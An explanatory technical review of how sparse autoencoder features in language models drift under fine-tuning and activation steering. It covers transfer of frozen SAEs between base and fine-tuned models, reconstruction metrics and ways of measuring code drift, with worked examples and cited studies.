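# How sparse autoencoder features drift under fine-tuning and activation steering

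## What sparse autoencoder features are and four ways they can change

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a short list of active features. Researchers use SAEs to study language models because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while an SAE feature more often responds to one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for bugs in computer code and for insincere praise.

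Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often train one and reuse it on a fine-tuned version of the model or on activations pushed in a chosen direction. In both cases, the activations differ from those in the SAE's training data, and its features can change in some respects but not others.

### Activations, fine-tuning and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a vector of n numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and x below stands for its value at one token after one chosen layer. Templeton and colleagues point out that the residual stream has, to a first approximation, no privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes are no more meaningful than any other directions. A method for finding meaningful directions therefore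 has to learn them.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Chopra's *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies the supervised kind, in which the loss is the summed negative log-probability of the desired response to each prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same text can produce a different x. Steering edits x directly while the model runs, without changing the weights, and the later layers compute from the edited vector.

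### From an activation to a code

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form of an SAE, which comes down to two equations:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature, and b holds one bias per feature, so Ex + b gives every feature a score. The function σ sets most of those scores to zero. The result, f(x), is the code. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction dᵢ in the residual stream. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector c plus a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Each feature thus has an encoder row that detects it and a decoder direction that writes it, and the equations don't require the two to be parallel.

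SAEs differ mainly in σ. The oldest choice, ReLU, replaces negative scores with zero and passes positive ones through. Too many features would stay active if nothing pushed the scores down, so the training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty on feature activity. Templeton and colleagues multiply each fᵢ(x) by the length of dᵢ, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction. A feature's strength is therefore meaningful only once the length of its direction is fixed, so any comparison of two SAEs must account for those lengths.

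*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains another weakness of ReLU geometrically. A feature fires only above a threshold, and its strength is measured from that same threshold, so raising the threshold to remove false positives makes the genuine activations too small.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use the TopK rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They keep the k highest scores, set the rest to zero and train on reconstruction error alone, without the penalty. A feature can therefore become inactive because another feature's score rose, even if its own score stays the same. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs, gives each feature its own threshold θᵢ. A score above θᵢ passes through unchanged and a score below it becomes zero, so a feature that rises past its threshold jumps from 0 to about θᵢ. The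 JumpReLU penalty depends only on how many features are active, not on how strongly they activate.

### Measuring how well the SAE fits

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. It was below 300 for each of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used TopK SAEs with 65,536 features and k, and therefore L0, set to 100.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the mean of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

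*Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, points out that FVU does not measure how the reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. A small error in an important direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Researchers therefore also splice the SAE into the model, replacing x with x̂ during the run, and record how much the next-token prediction loss rises.

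Some papers turn that rise into a percentage of "loss recovered", relative to a model whose activations at that layer are all zero. Gao and colleagues think this measure makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores high. Their own 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with its reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

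Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Two ways to steer with a feature

The simpler operation adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

The other is clamping, which sets the feature to a chosen value v. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the reconstruction and the error that the SAE leaves, x = x̂ + r. They change fᵢ(x) to v inside the reconstruction, leave r as it was and add the two parts together again:

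x′ = x̂ + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ + r = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Clamping thus adds the decoder direction in an amount that varies from token to token. Where the feature is inactive, this equals plain addition with α = v. Keeping r limits the edit to the decoder direction. Without r, the later layers would receive x̂ instead of x, even at tokens where v already equals fᵢ(x). Because x̂ can be missing up to 35% of the variance, this substitution could alter the output by itself.

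Templeton and colleagues express v in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and they typically try values between −10 and 10. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times, the output usually became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Interesting effects mostly required values outside the feature's normal range. Steered activations are therefore often far from anything in the SAE's training data, and the encoder won't necessarily return v if it is run again on x′.

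### Why the dictionary is not a basis

A basis of an n-dimensional space has exactly n independent vectors, and every point has one set of coordinates in it. An SAE dictionary has far more than n directions. Chopra worked with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model whose residual stream has 1,152 dimensions, and with SAEs of 16,384 to 262,144 features, or roughly 14 to 228 directions per dimension. The same vector can therefore be written as a combination of these directions in infinitely many ways. The encoder determines which one is used, so the code depends on the encoder as well as on x.

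*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares them with a true basis from principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance they carry. This basis reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about as large as the number of dimensions. An SAE represents each activation with fewer nonzero coordinates, but its reconstruction is approximate and the coordinates are not unique.

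People who treat a dictionary as a fixed basis mean something looser. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen SAE as a "fixed coordinate system" for measuring how training changes a model. Chopra calls it a "frozen semantic basis" and argues that, since the SAE's weights never move, any change in the code reflects a change in the model. This argument is sound, but it establishes only that something in the model changed, not how much. The word "semantic" also implies that a given feature still responds to the same kind of text and still pushes the output the same way, which freezing the SAE does not guarantee.

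### Four kinds of drift

Code drift is a change in which features fire on the same input, or how strongly, measured with a frozen SAE. Direction drift is a change in a feature's decoder direction between two trained SAEs, so it can arise only when someone retrains the SAE. Meaning drift is a change in the kind of input on which a feature fires. Effect drift is a change in what the model does when someone steers the feature. Galichin and colleagues use "feature drift" for systematic changes in when and how existing features activate, which covers code drift and much of meaning drift.

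A two-dimensional example shows how the four kinds of change differ. The dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6). These directions are not a basis, because d₃ = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂. The point (0.8, 0.6) therefore has at least two exact codes, (0, 0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Each encoder row equals its decoder direction, the biases are zero, and the activation function is TopK with k = 1.

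An activation of length 1 at an angle of 17° to the first axis is x = (0.956, 0.292). The three features score 0.956, 0.292 and 0.940, so feature 1 has the highest score and the code is (0.956, 0, 0). If fine-tuning turns the activation by three degrees, to (0.940, 0.342), the scores become 0.940, 0.342 and 0.957. Feature 3 now has the highest score, and the code is (0, 0, 0.957). The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes have a cosine similarity of 0. The squared reconstruction error only goes from 8.5% of the squared length to 8.4%, so someone who looked only at reconstruction would miss the change.

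This happened because the activation crossed about 18.4°, the angle at which features 1 and 3 tie. A three-degree turn from 5° to 8° would have left feature 1 stronger. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), which studies how far stored activations can be compressed for SAE training, describes the general case. A TopK SAE is piecewise affine. Within a region, the same features stay active and their strengths change smoothly. At a border between regions, a feature becomes active or inactive. That study looks at changes to x caused by compression error, but the geometry is the same whatever moves x.

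The drop in code similarity also depends on how the SAE selects features. A JumpReLU SAE with all thresholds at 0.95 would give the same two codes as TopK here. A plain ReLU SAE with these encoder rows would keep all three features active in both codes, which would have a cosine similarity of 0.999. A small movement of the model can therefore cause a large drop in code similarity when the SAE has a sharp cutoff.

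To show how features affect the output, suppose the later layers compute a single score that initially equals the second coordinate of x. Adding one unit of d₃ then raises the score by 0.6. The table shows one change at a time, starting from the activation at 17°.

| Change | Squared error | Cosine of old and new code | Cosine of old and new d₃ | Effect of adding d₃ once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
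| Activation turns by 3° | 8.4% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Activation shrinks by 10% | 8.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Later layers change: score is now 0.6 × first coordinate − 0.8 × second | 8.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retraining turns d₃ by 10° and leaves the encoder alone | 8.5% | 1 | 0.985 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning that touches only the layers after the SAE cannot alter x when the model reads the same text. The code stays identical, and yet feature 3 has lost its hold on the output: effect drift with no code drift at all. When the activation shrinks, feature 1 falls from 0.956 to 0.861, which is code drift that cosine similarity misses. (The JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 0.95 would fall silent altogether.)

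Meaning drift requires changes on more than one input. Suppose tokens about weather sit at 17° and tokens about sport at 37°, so that feature 3 fires on sport alone. If fine-tuning turns every weather token by 3°, feature 3 becomes a feature for weather and sport. If it turns only one weather token in a thousand, the code drifts on that token, but "sport" is still a fair description of the feature. Meaning drift without code drift is impossible for a frozen SAE, because a feature cannot start firing on a new kind of input unless its code changes on those inputs. The codes can appear unchanged only if the test text lacks the inputs that changed.

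Direction drift does not always bring effect drift with it, although it brings some in the last row of the table. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) approximates the change in output from removing a feature as −fᵢ(x) J dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) is the feature's code, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and the matrix J gives the response of the output, through the later layers, to small changes in x. J can map two perpendicular directions to the same change in output. The approximation assumes small edits, and clamping a feature to ten times its maximum is probably not a small edit. The paper also proves that two features from different SAEs can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion and have perpendicular directions, with exact reconstruction in both cases.

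### Which measurement detects which drift

To measure code drift, researchers run the same text through both models and encode both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE. Chopra takes the cosine similarity of the two codes at each token. Galichin and colleagues divide the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This ratio detects features switching on or off but not changes in their strength. Ning and colleagues average the absolute change in each feature over all tokens, which would detect the 10% shrinkage in the table.

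The text has to be the same word for word, because paraphrasing it can change the code considerably even without fine-tuning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in TopK SAEs, features near the cutoff drop out when someone paraphrases a passage, and that this affects rare features most.

Measuring direction drift requires a second SAE and a way to match its features to those of the first. Researchers usually match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, but the result depends on the threshold. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a stricter threshold lowers the share of features that count as stable. SAEs trained on the same unchanged model already differ from one another, so a measured rotation of ten degrees means little without a null step, which is to train another SAE on the original model with the same recipe.

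To detect meaning drift, researchers compare the passages on which a feature fires in each model. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate such passages from 0 to 3 for how well they matched the feature's description. This tests whether the feature fires only where it should. They found it harder to test whether it fires everywhere it should. A feature could stop firing on half its inputs while the passages that activate it most strongly still match its description very well. Their example passages also included none of the dialogue data used to fine-tune Claude, so they would not reveal a shift confined to dialogue.

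Detecting effect drift requires steering both models with the same feature, prompts and dose, then comparing the outputs. If the experimenter sets the dose as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation and recomputes that maximum after fine-tuning, code drift changes the dose, and the outputs may differ for that reason alone.

FVU and the spliced loss do not directly detect any of the four changes. They measure how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, which the three-degree turn barely affected. The theoretical part of *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses a linear autoencoder as a stand-in for an SAE, reaches a similar conclusion. When the subspace that matters for reconstruction moves, a frozen dictionary has a higher reconstruction error. Adapting the dictionary can remove the added error, but this guarantees nothing about individual features.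 It is still sensible to check reconstruction first, because a code that cannot rebuild x is a poor guide to what x contains.

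## Whether an SAE trained on the base model still reconstructs a fine-tuned model

To find out whether a frozen SAE can still rebuild a fine-tuned model's activations, researchers run a transfer test, which in its full form has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations at one layer.
2. Train a second SAE, by the same recipe, on the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer.
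3. Run some text through the fine-tuned model and pass its activations through each SAE.
4. Compare FVU, L0 and the rise in prediction loss when each reconstruction replaces the real activation.

The second SAE's score is the standard for judging the frozen SAE's. Without it, a high FVU could mean either that the frozen SAE no longer fits or that the fine-tuned model's activations are harder for any SAE to reconstruct. Some experimenters skip step 2 to save compute and only compare the frozen SAE's scores on the fine-tuned and base models, which cannot separate the two explanations.

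### Early tests on chat models

In 2024, interpretability researchers ran the full test on three small open models, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, and on their chat versions. They trained every SAE on the Pile, a large public collection of text, at a middle layer of the residual stream. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 features each and were trained on 800 million tokens.

The frozen SAEs transferred well on Mistral and Qwen. In Mistral's chat version, the loss was nearly the same with the frozen SAE spliced in as with the SAE trained on that model, although the frozen one needed more active features per token. The chat model's own loss on this text was 1.70, and zeroing the layer raised it to 10.37. Over a range that wide, "loss recovered" is a lenient measure, as Gao and colleagues warned. An SAE that raised the loss by 10% would still score 98%.

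Chat models mostly handle conversations, so the researchers also had Mistral's chat version answer about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on the prompts and replies. Both reconstructed worse than on the Pile, and the frozen SAE again did about as well as the other. But neither SAE had trained on conversations, and one that had might have done better than both.

All these scores exclude tokens whose activations have unusually large norms, which make up fewer than 1% of tokens. In Mistral's chat version, about half of these outliers were beginning-of-sequence (BOS) tokens, and most of the rest were newlines. An SAE trained on one version of a model reconstructed the other version's outliers very poorly. Because later tokens can attend to the BOS token, reconstructing it badly also degrades the predictions that follow.

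A few such tokens can dominate the average error. Suppose one activation in 500 is 30 times as long as the others, and the SAE returns zero for it but has an FVU of 0.20 on the rest. If the average activation is zero and each ordinary activation has a squared length of 1, the long one adds 900 to the squared error and the other 499 add about 100 in total. The overall FVU is 0.71.

The researchers fixed the outlier problem by training the base Mistral SAE a little more on the chat model's activations. After 5 million tokens, it reconstructed activations, including outliers, about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, and had a lower L0. This took 160 times fewer tokens but only ten times fewer training steps (about 19,500 instead of 195,000), because the researchers used batches of 256 tokens instead of 4,096. They did not check whether the repaired SAE's features were as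 interpretable as those of the SAE trained from scratch. The additional training also changed the SAE's weights, so its features may have changed direction.

On Gemma v1 2B, the frozen SAE did not transfer at all. The researchers attributed this to the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions, which differed far more than is usual for a fine-tuned model. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on one failure among three pairs of models.

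### Predicting transfer from the activations

Measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the activations might take less compute and still warn that an SAE will transfer poorly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024) compared the activations of base and fine-tuned models token by token, before applying any SAE. The mean cosine similarity was 0.67 between Gemma-2b and a version fine-tuned on Python code, and 0.96 between Mistral-7B and MetaMath-Mistral, a version fine-tuned on maths problems.

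They then applied public SAEs, trained on the two base models, to 256,000 tokens of each SAE's training text. The Gemma SAE had 16,384 features and took activations from layer 6, and the Mistral SAE had 65,536 features and took activations from layer 8. The FVU and loss figures below exclude the outlier activations.

| Model | FVU | L0 | Rise in loss with the SAE spliced in | Features that never fired |
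|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, base | 0.03 | 53.6 | 0.51 | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2b, Python | 11.27 | 84.7 | 4.21 | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.32 | 83.4 | 0.15 | 0.76% |
| MetaMath-Mistral | 0.42 | 90.2 | 0.16 | 0.64% |

An FVU of 11 is surprisingly bad for activations that still have a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the originals. Part of the reason may be the constant c, which the decoder adds to every reconstruction. If fine-tuning shifts the average activation, c is off by the same amount on every token. FVU divides that error by the variance around the new average, which can be much smaller than the shift.

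For MetaMath-Mistral, FVU rose by 0.10 while the loss penalty barely changed. Kutsyk and colleagues did not train an SAE on the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much of that increase a new SAE would have avoided. They also tested only on general text, so they would have missed most of the change if maths training changed Mistral mainly on maths problems.

SAE quality followed cosine similarity in these two cases, but the cases also differ in other ways. The Python model started from Gemma's instruction-tuned version, so two rounds of fine-tuning separate it from the base model, while only one separates MetaMath-Mistral from its base. The first round may have been enough to break the SAE, since the base SAE had already failed on Gemma's chat version. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on Python. Training an SAE on the instruction-tuned Gemma and applying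 it to the Python model would be a cleaner test. Kutsyk and colleagues call the link between activation similarity and transfer an unproven heuristic.

For each model pair, they also sampled up to 1,000 individual features that fired on between one token in 100,000 and one in ten, and correlated each one's activations in the base and fine-tuned models. The mean correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma features still correlated above 0.8, even though the SAE could no longer reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations. They note that this could be noise, but it suggests that some features may survive when reconstruction fails.

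Nearly half of the Gemma SAE's features had never fired on the base model's activations. Almost all of these fired on the fine-tuned model's, but only weakly, and the highest activation in a sample of 100 was 1.1. A feature that first fires after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the activations have moved into a direction the SAE had left unused, rather than that the model has learned something new.

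Kutsyk and colleagues also compared each feature's direct effect on the output in the base and fine-tuned models. They calculated this effect by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The effects correlated at 0.95 for Gemma and 0.9996 for Mistral. But a frozen SAE has the same decoder directions in both models, so these correlations show only that the unembedding matrix changed little, as they added in a correction.

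### Transfer at different depths

The experiments above used layers in the first half or the middle of each model. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests six depths in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. At each depth, the paper compares a TopK SAE trained on the base model with one trained on the instruction-tuned version, at several values of L0. Each SAE has about 16,000 features.

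At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the frozen base-model SAE and the SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model had nearly the same effect on the instruction-tuned model's loss. Their effects differed at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. The gap at layer 27 also appeared when the model wrote replies to instructions, with the frozen SAE raising the loss much more than the other.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the tuned model needs for following instructions. Fine-tuning could also produce the same gap by rotating or stretching directions that the base model already had. Either way, a test at a middle layer does not show that an SAE will transfer near the output, where changes from each layer have had the most chance to accumulate.

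The early-layer results are weaker evidence than they appear. In Dream-7B, replacing an early layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowers the loss, so a good loss there does not mean the reconstruction is faithful. When Wang and colleagues put both SAEs into the base model, the two had similar effects on the loss at layer 1 but clearly different reconstruction scores. Their reconstruction score is also more lenient than FVU because it divides the squared error by the average squared length of the activations, not by their variance, and so gives an SAE credit for reproducing the average activation.

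### When fine-tuning makes reconstruction easier

Fine-tuning can also make a model's activations easier to reconstruct. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-written text from human text. They trained the public Gemma Scope SAEs further on this detector's activations and, for comparison, separately on the base model's activations for the same text.

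The detector's SAEs had an FVU of 0.03 to 0.05, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 for the base model's. They also used fewer features per token, about 7 at layer 22 compared with 74 for the base model's SAE. Each SAE reconstructed its own model's activations, so this comparison doesn't test transfer. The lower FVU may mean only that the detector's activations had become simpler. If 90% of their variance lay along one direction separating human from AI text, an SAE that captured that direction and half of the remaining variance would reach an FVU of 0.05.

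Dugan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each set of features and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. On text like the training data, the classifier scored 97.5 with the detector's features and 92.6 with the base model's. But on a test set from unfamiliar sources, it scored 76.1 with the detector's features, 92.2 with the base model's, and 88.9 with those from the original Gemma Scope SAEs, which had no further training. On RAID, another benchmark of unfamiliar text, it scored about 92 with all three.

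The fine-tuned detector scored only 75.2 on unfamiliar text without any SAE, so the poor result there came from the model and not the SAE. An SAE that reconstructs a model very well can also reproduce its weaknesses. In transfer tests, FVU values are comparable only when both SAEs are run on the same activations, so the lower FVU that Dugan and colleagues found on the fine-tuned model does not show that the base SAE would have failed there.

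### Models trained from different starting points

Fine-tuned models share most of their history with the base model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested SAE transfer between models that share none, using nine copies of Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters), each trained from different random starting weights. McCann trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the others at seven points in the residual stream.

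The SAE reconstructed activations poorly. Its average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ranged from 0.25 at best to 3.11 at worst. It was above 1 everywhere from layer 2 onward, which means that predicting the average activation would have given a smaller error. The copies had learned to do much the same thing, but the SAE's encoder directions did not match the directions of their features.

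A single rotation repaired most of the damage. Suppose the rows of matrix A are the first model's activations and the rows of B are the second model's on the same tokens, with the averages subtracted. Orthogonal Procrustes, a standard alignment method, finds the matrix R that minimises

‖BR − A‖²

where R may rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition BᵀA = USVᵀ, which gives R = UVᵀ. Once McCann had applied R to the second model's activations, the unchanged SAE reached an FVU of 0.01 to 0.15.

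The rotations were very large. The distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector where it is, follows from

‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 tr(R)

where n is the number of dimensions and tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. If R changes nothing, the trace is n and the distance is zero. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so for Pythia's 512 dimensions the expected distance is √1,024, or 32.0. McCann measured an average of 31.99. By this measure, one model's coordinates reveal nothing about another's.

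Another of his results is hard to reconcile with this. When he trained a separate SAE on each copy, the features' decoder directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with their best matches in another copy's SAE, before any rotation. If the spaces differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 features should usually have a cosine below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same initial weights and changed little during training, but that is a guess. The discrepancy affects how to interpret matching decoder directions, but it does not undermine the finding that an SAE trained on one copy fails on another and that a rotation restores its reconstruction.

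### Why fine-tuning usually preserves the coordinates

The rotation result suggests why SAEs transfer. Rotating a model's entire residual stream doesn't change the model's output if every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is adjusted to match. This assumes that any separate scaling of coordinates in the normalisation layers has first been absorbed into the weights. The training loss is therefore the same for every rotation, and the random starting weights largely determine which one a model ends up with.

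Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it also starts in the base model's coordinates. These rotations of the whole space do not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along them. Common optimisers such as Adam can still cause some rotation because they rescale each weight's gradient separately, but this rotation does not lower the loss. On this account, fine-tuning changes what the task requires and mostly keeps the base model's coordinates. McCann similarly suggests that SAEs transfer to chat models because the rotation between the base and chat models is small, though he did not measure it.

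However, an SAE trained on one model can fail to reconstruct another even when the second model continues training from the first's weights. McCann also compared two checkpoints of one Pythia model, from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of its original training. At layer 3, an SAE trained on one checkpoint had an FVU of 1.86 on the other. A rotation reduced this to 0.27, compared with 0.09 for an SAE on its own checkpoint. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which by the formula above implies an average cosine of 0.72 for the angles of rotation. This corresponds to about 44°, compared with 90° for a random rotation. In a shorter account, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann calls this the most dubious part of his work because it covers one layer of one model at two checkpoints.

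Those checkpoints span almost all of pretraining, and most fine-tuning is far shorter. The result still suggests that transfer depends on how far training moves the weights, which fits the failure on Gemma v1 2B. A Procrustes fit between Gemma's base and chat versions would help explain that failure. If fine-tuning had only rotated the coordinates, one matrix multiplication would make the old SAE usable again, but if it had added directions or stretched existing ones, a rotation would leave much of the error.

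### Why good reconstruction does not prove that features are stable

In McCann's rotated models, the borrowed SAE reconstructed activations well, but often with different features or different strengths. It explained at least 85% of the variance after rotation. When McCann correlated each feature's activations in one model with its activations in another on the same text, however, the average correlation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. About half of the features correlated above 0.5 at the best layer, and only 15% did at the worst.

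A baseline from the same study helps explain this. McCann took SAEs trained on a tiny bracket-matching model and tested them on random Gaussian vectors with the same average and covariance as the real activations. The SAEs reached an FVU of 0.02 to 0.06, even though these vectors contain no sparse features. At least for those SAEs, a low FVU on another model's activations could therefore mean only that the two sets of activations vary in the same directions.

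Different combinations of features can also represent the same vector. On Mistral's chat version, the frozen SAE matched the other SAE's loss but used more features per token, a difference the loss doesn't measure. Kutsyk and colleagues' feature correlations are better evidence of stability because they compare features directly, but a minority of features can change even when the average correlation is high.

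Changes in rare features are the easiest to miss. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance on that token. If it stopped firing and nothing replaced it, the overall FVU would rise by about 0.000005.

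## How feature activations shift when the SAE is kept frozen

Because reconstruction scores can miss changes in individual features, some researchers compare the codes of the original and fine-tuned models directly. The codes usually differ much more than the activations do, and interpreting that gap takes care.

### Four fine-tuning runs on one small model

Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, on four tasks, using a fresh copy for each. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in MultiNLI, solves school maths problems in GSM8K, learns to refuse harmful requests in WildJailbreak, and writes function calls in JSON in the tool-calling task. The first three runs used 2,000 training examples each, and the tool-calling run used only 50.

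The frozen SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, a public set trained on this instruction-tuned model. They use JumpReLU and come in three widths (about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features). Chopra applied them at layers 7, 13 and 22. The comparison used 100 held-out examples per task, except for tool calling, which had 13. The table gives the average cosine similarity at the end of training, first for the activations and then for the codes of the widest SAE.

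| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra found the same gap between activations and codes at all three SAE widths. Much of the drop in code similarity came early. At layer 22, similarity had fallen to 0.740 for MultiNLI and 0.762 for WildJailbreak after 400 training examples. The tool-calling model's codes stayed the most similar, but it had the least opportunity to change because it was trained on only 50 examples.

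Chopra's introduction gives different code similarities for MultiNLI: 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 at layers 7, 13 and 22. No training step in the results table has all three values, although the activation similarities in the introduction match the table's last step. The table covers only the widest SAE, so the introduction probably reports a narrower one, but Chopra doesn't explain the difference. Both figures for layer 22 show a large drop.

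All of these measurements use text from the task the model had just trained on. Kutsyk and colleagues tested their maths-tuned Mistral only on general text and found little change, so the two studies' findings could both be true of very similar models.

### Why codes can change more than activations

Cosine similarity falls slowly as two vectors begin to diverge, so a cosine near 1 can correspond to a sizeable movement. If two vectors have the same length, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 cos) times that length. The activations therefore moved by about 9% of their length at layer 7, where the cosine was 0.996, and about 28% at layer 22, where it was 0.960. By the same formula, the MultiNLI codes moved by 50% of their length at layer 7 and 94% at layer 22. The codes still moved much further than the activations, but the difference is smaller when measured by distance than by cosine. The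 codes probably changed more at layer 22 mainly because the activations moved three times as far there.

A component that all tokens share can hide even more of the change. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose every activation is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a token-specific part of length 2 at right angles to it. Fine-tuning leaves the shared part alone and replaces the token-specific part with another of length 2, at right angles to both the old one and the shared part. The squared length is 10² + 2² = 104 before and after, and the dot product of the two activations is 100. Their cosine similarity is

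100 / 104 = 0.96

although the token-specific parts have a cosine of 0. Everything that distinguished this token from others has changed, and the raw cosine barely registers it.

An SAE is less affected by the shared part. Chopra's SAEs subtract a constant vector from the activation before encoding it and add it back when decoding. If that constant is close to the shared part, the code mostly describes the token-specific part and could change completely in this example. It is therefore fairer to compare the codes with centred activations, which have each model's average subtracted. Chopra reports only the uncentred cosine, so it is unclear how much of the gap in the table comes from the shared part.

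Sharp cutoffs also amplify small changes, by an amount that depends on how many features are close to the cutoff. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 5 and a score of 5.1, lowering the score by 0.2 drops its activation from 5.1 to 0, a change about 25 times as large. The same decrease would only lower the activation of a feature with a score of 20 to 19.8.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* tests whether TopK SAE features on an unchanged GPT-2 stay active when the input is paraphrased. Active features with scores closest to the cutoff became inactive on the paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Raising k, the number of features allowed to be active, from 32 to 128 lowered the average chance that a rare feature stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction improved.

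TopK does not shrink the features it keeps (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so the code loses a feature's full score when that feature drops out. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) notes that the fixed limit on active features also prevents a TopK SAE from encoding "yellow shovel" by adding the features for "yellow" to those for "shovel". The paper tested such phrases on SAEs without a fixed limit and found that adding adjectives still changed the set of features active on the noun much more than people would expect from the change in meaning. The set of active features therefore often changes even when the model and the object under discussion stay the same.

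### A measure without an SAE finds similar drift

If centring removes the shared component, a measure on centred activations should detect much of the change that the raw cosine misses. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, provide a test of this. They centre the activations of the base and fine-tuned models and find the k directions along which each set varies most. Their measure, the mean principal angle, is

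MPA = (1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ)

where the rows of each Q are one model's k directions and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. The angle is zero if the two models' activations vary within the same subspace, and it grows as the subspaces move apart.

While fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on conversations, Rofin and colleagues also encoded the activations at four layers with frozen SAEs of about 16,000 features. They report that the distance between the old and new codes and the mean principal angle "almost perfectly correlate", but they give no coefficient. The drift that Chopra calls hidden can therefore probably be detected without an SAE, as long as the measure ignores the average activation.

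The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities grow during training and any two growing quantities correlate. The angle also doesn't measure changes in individual features. If fine-tuning swapped two directions within the same subspace, the angle would be zero, but the codes could change completely.

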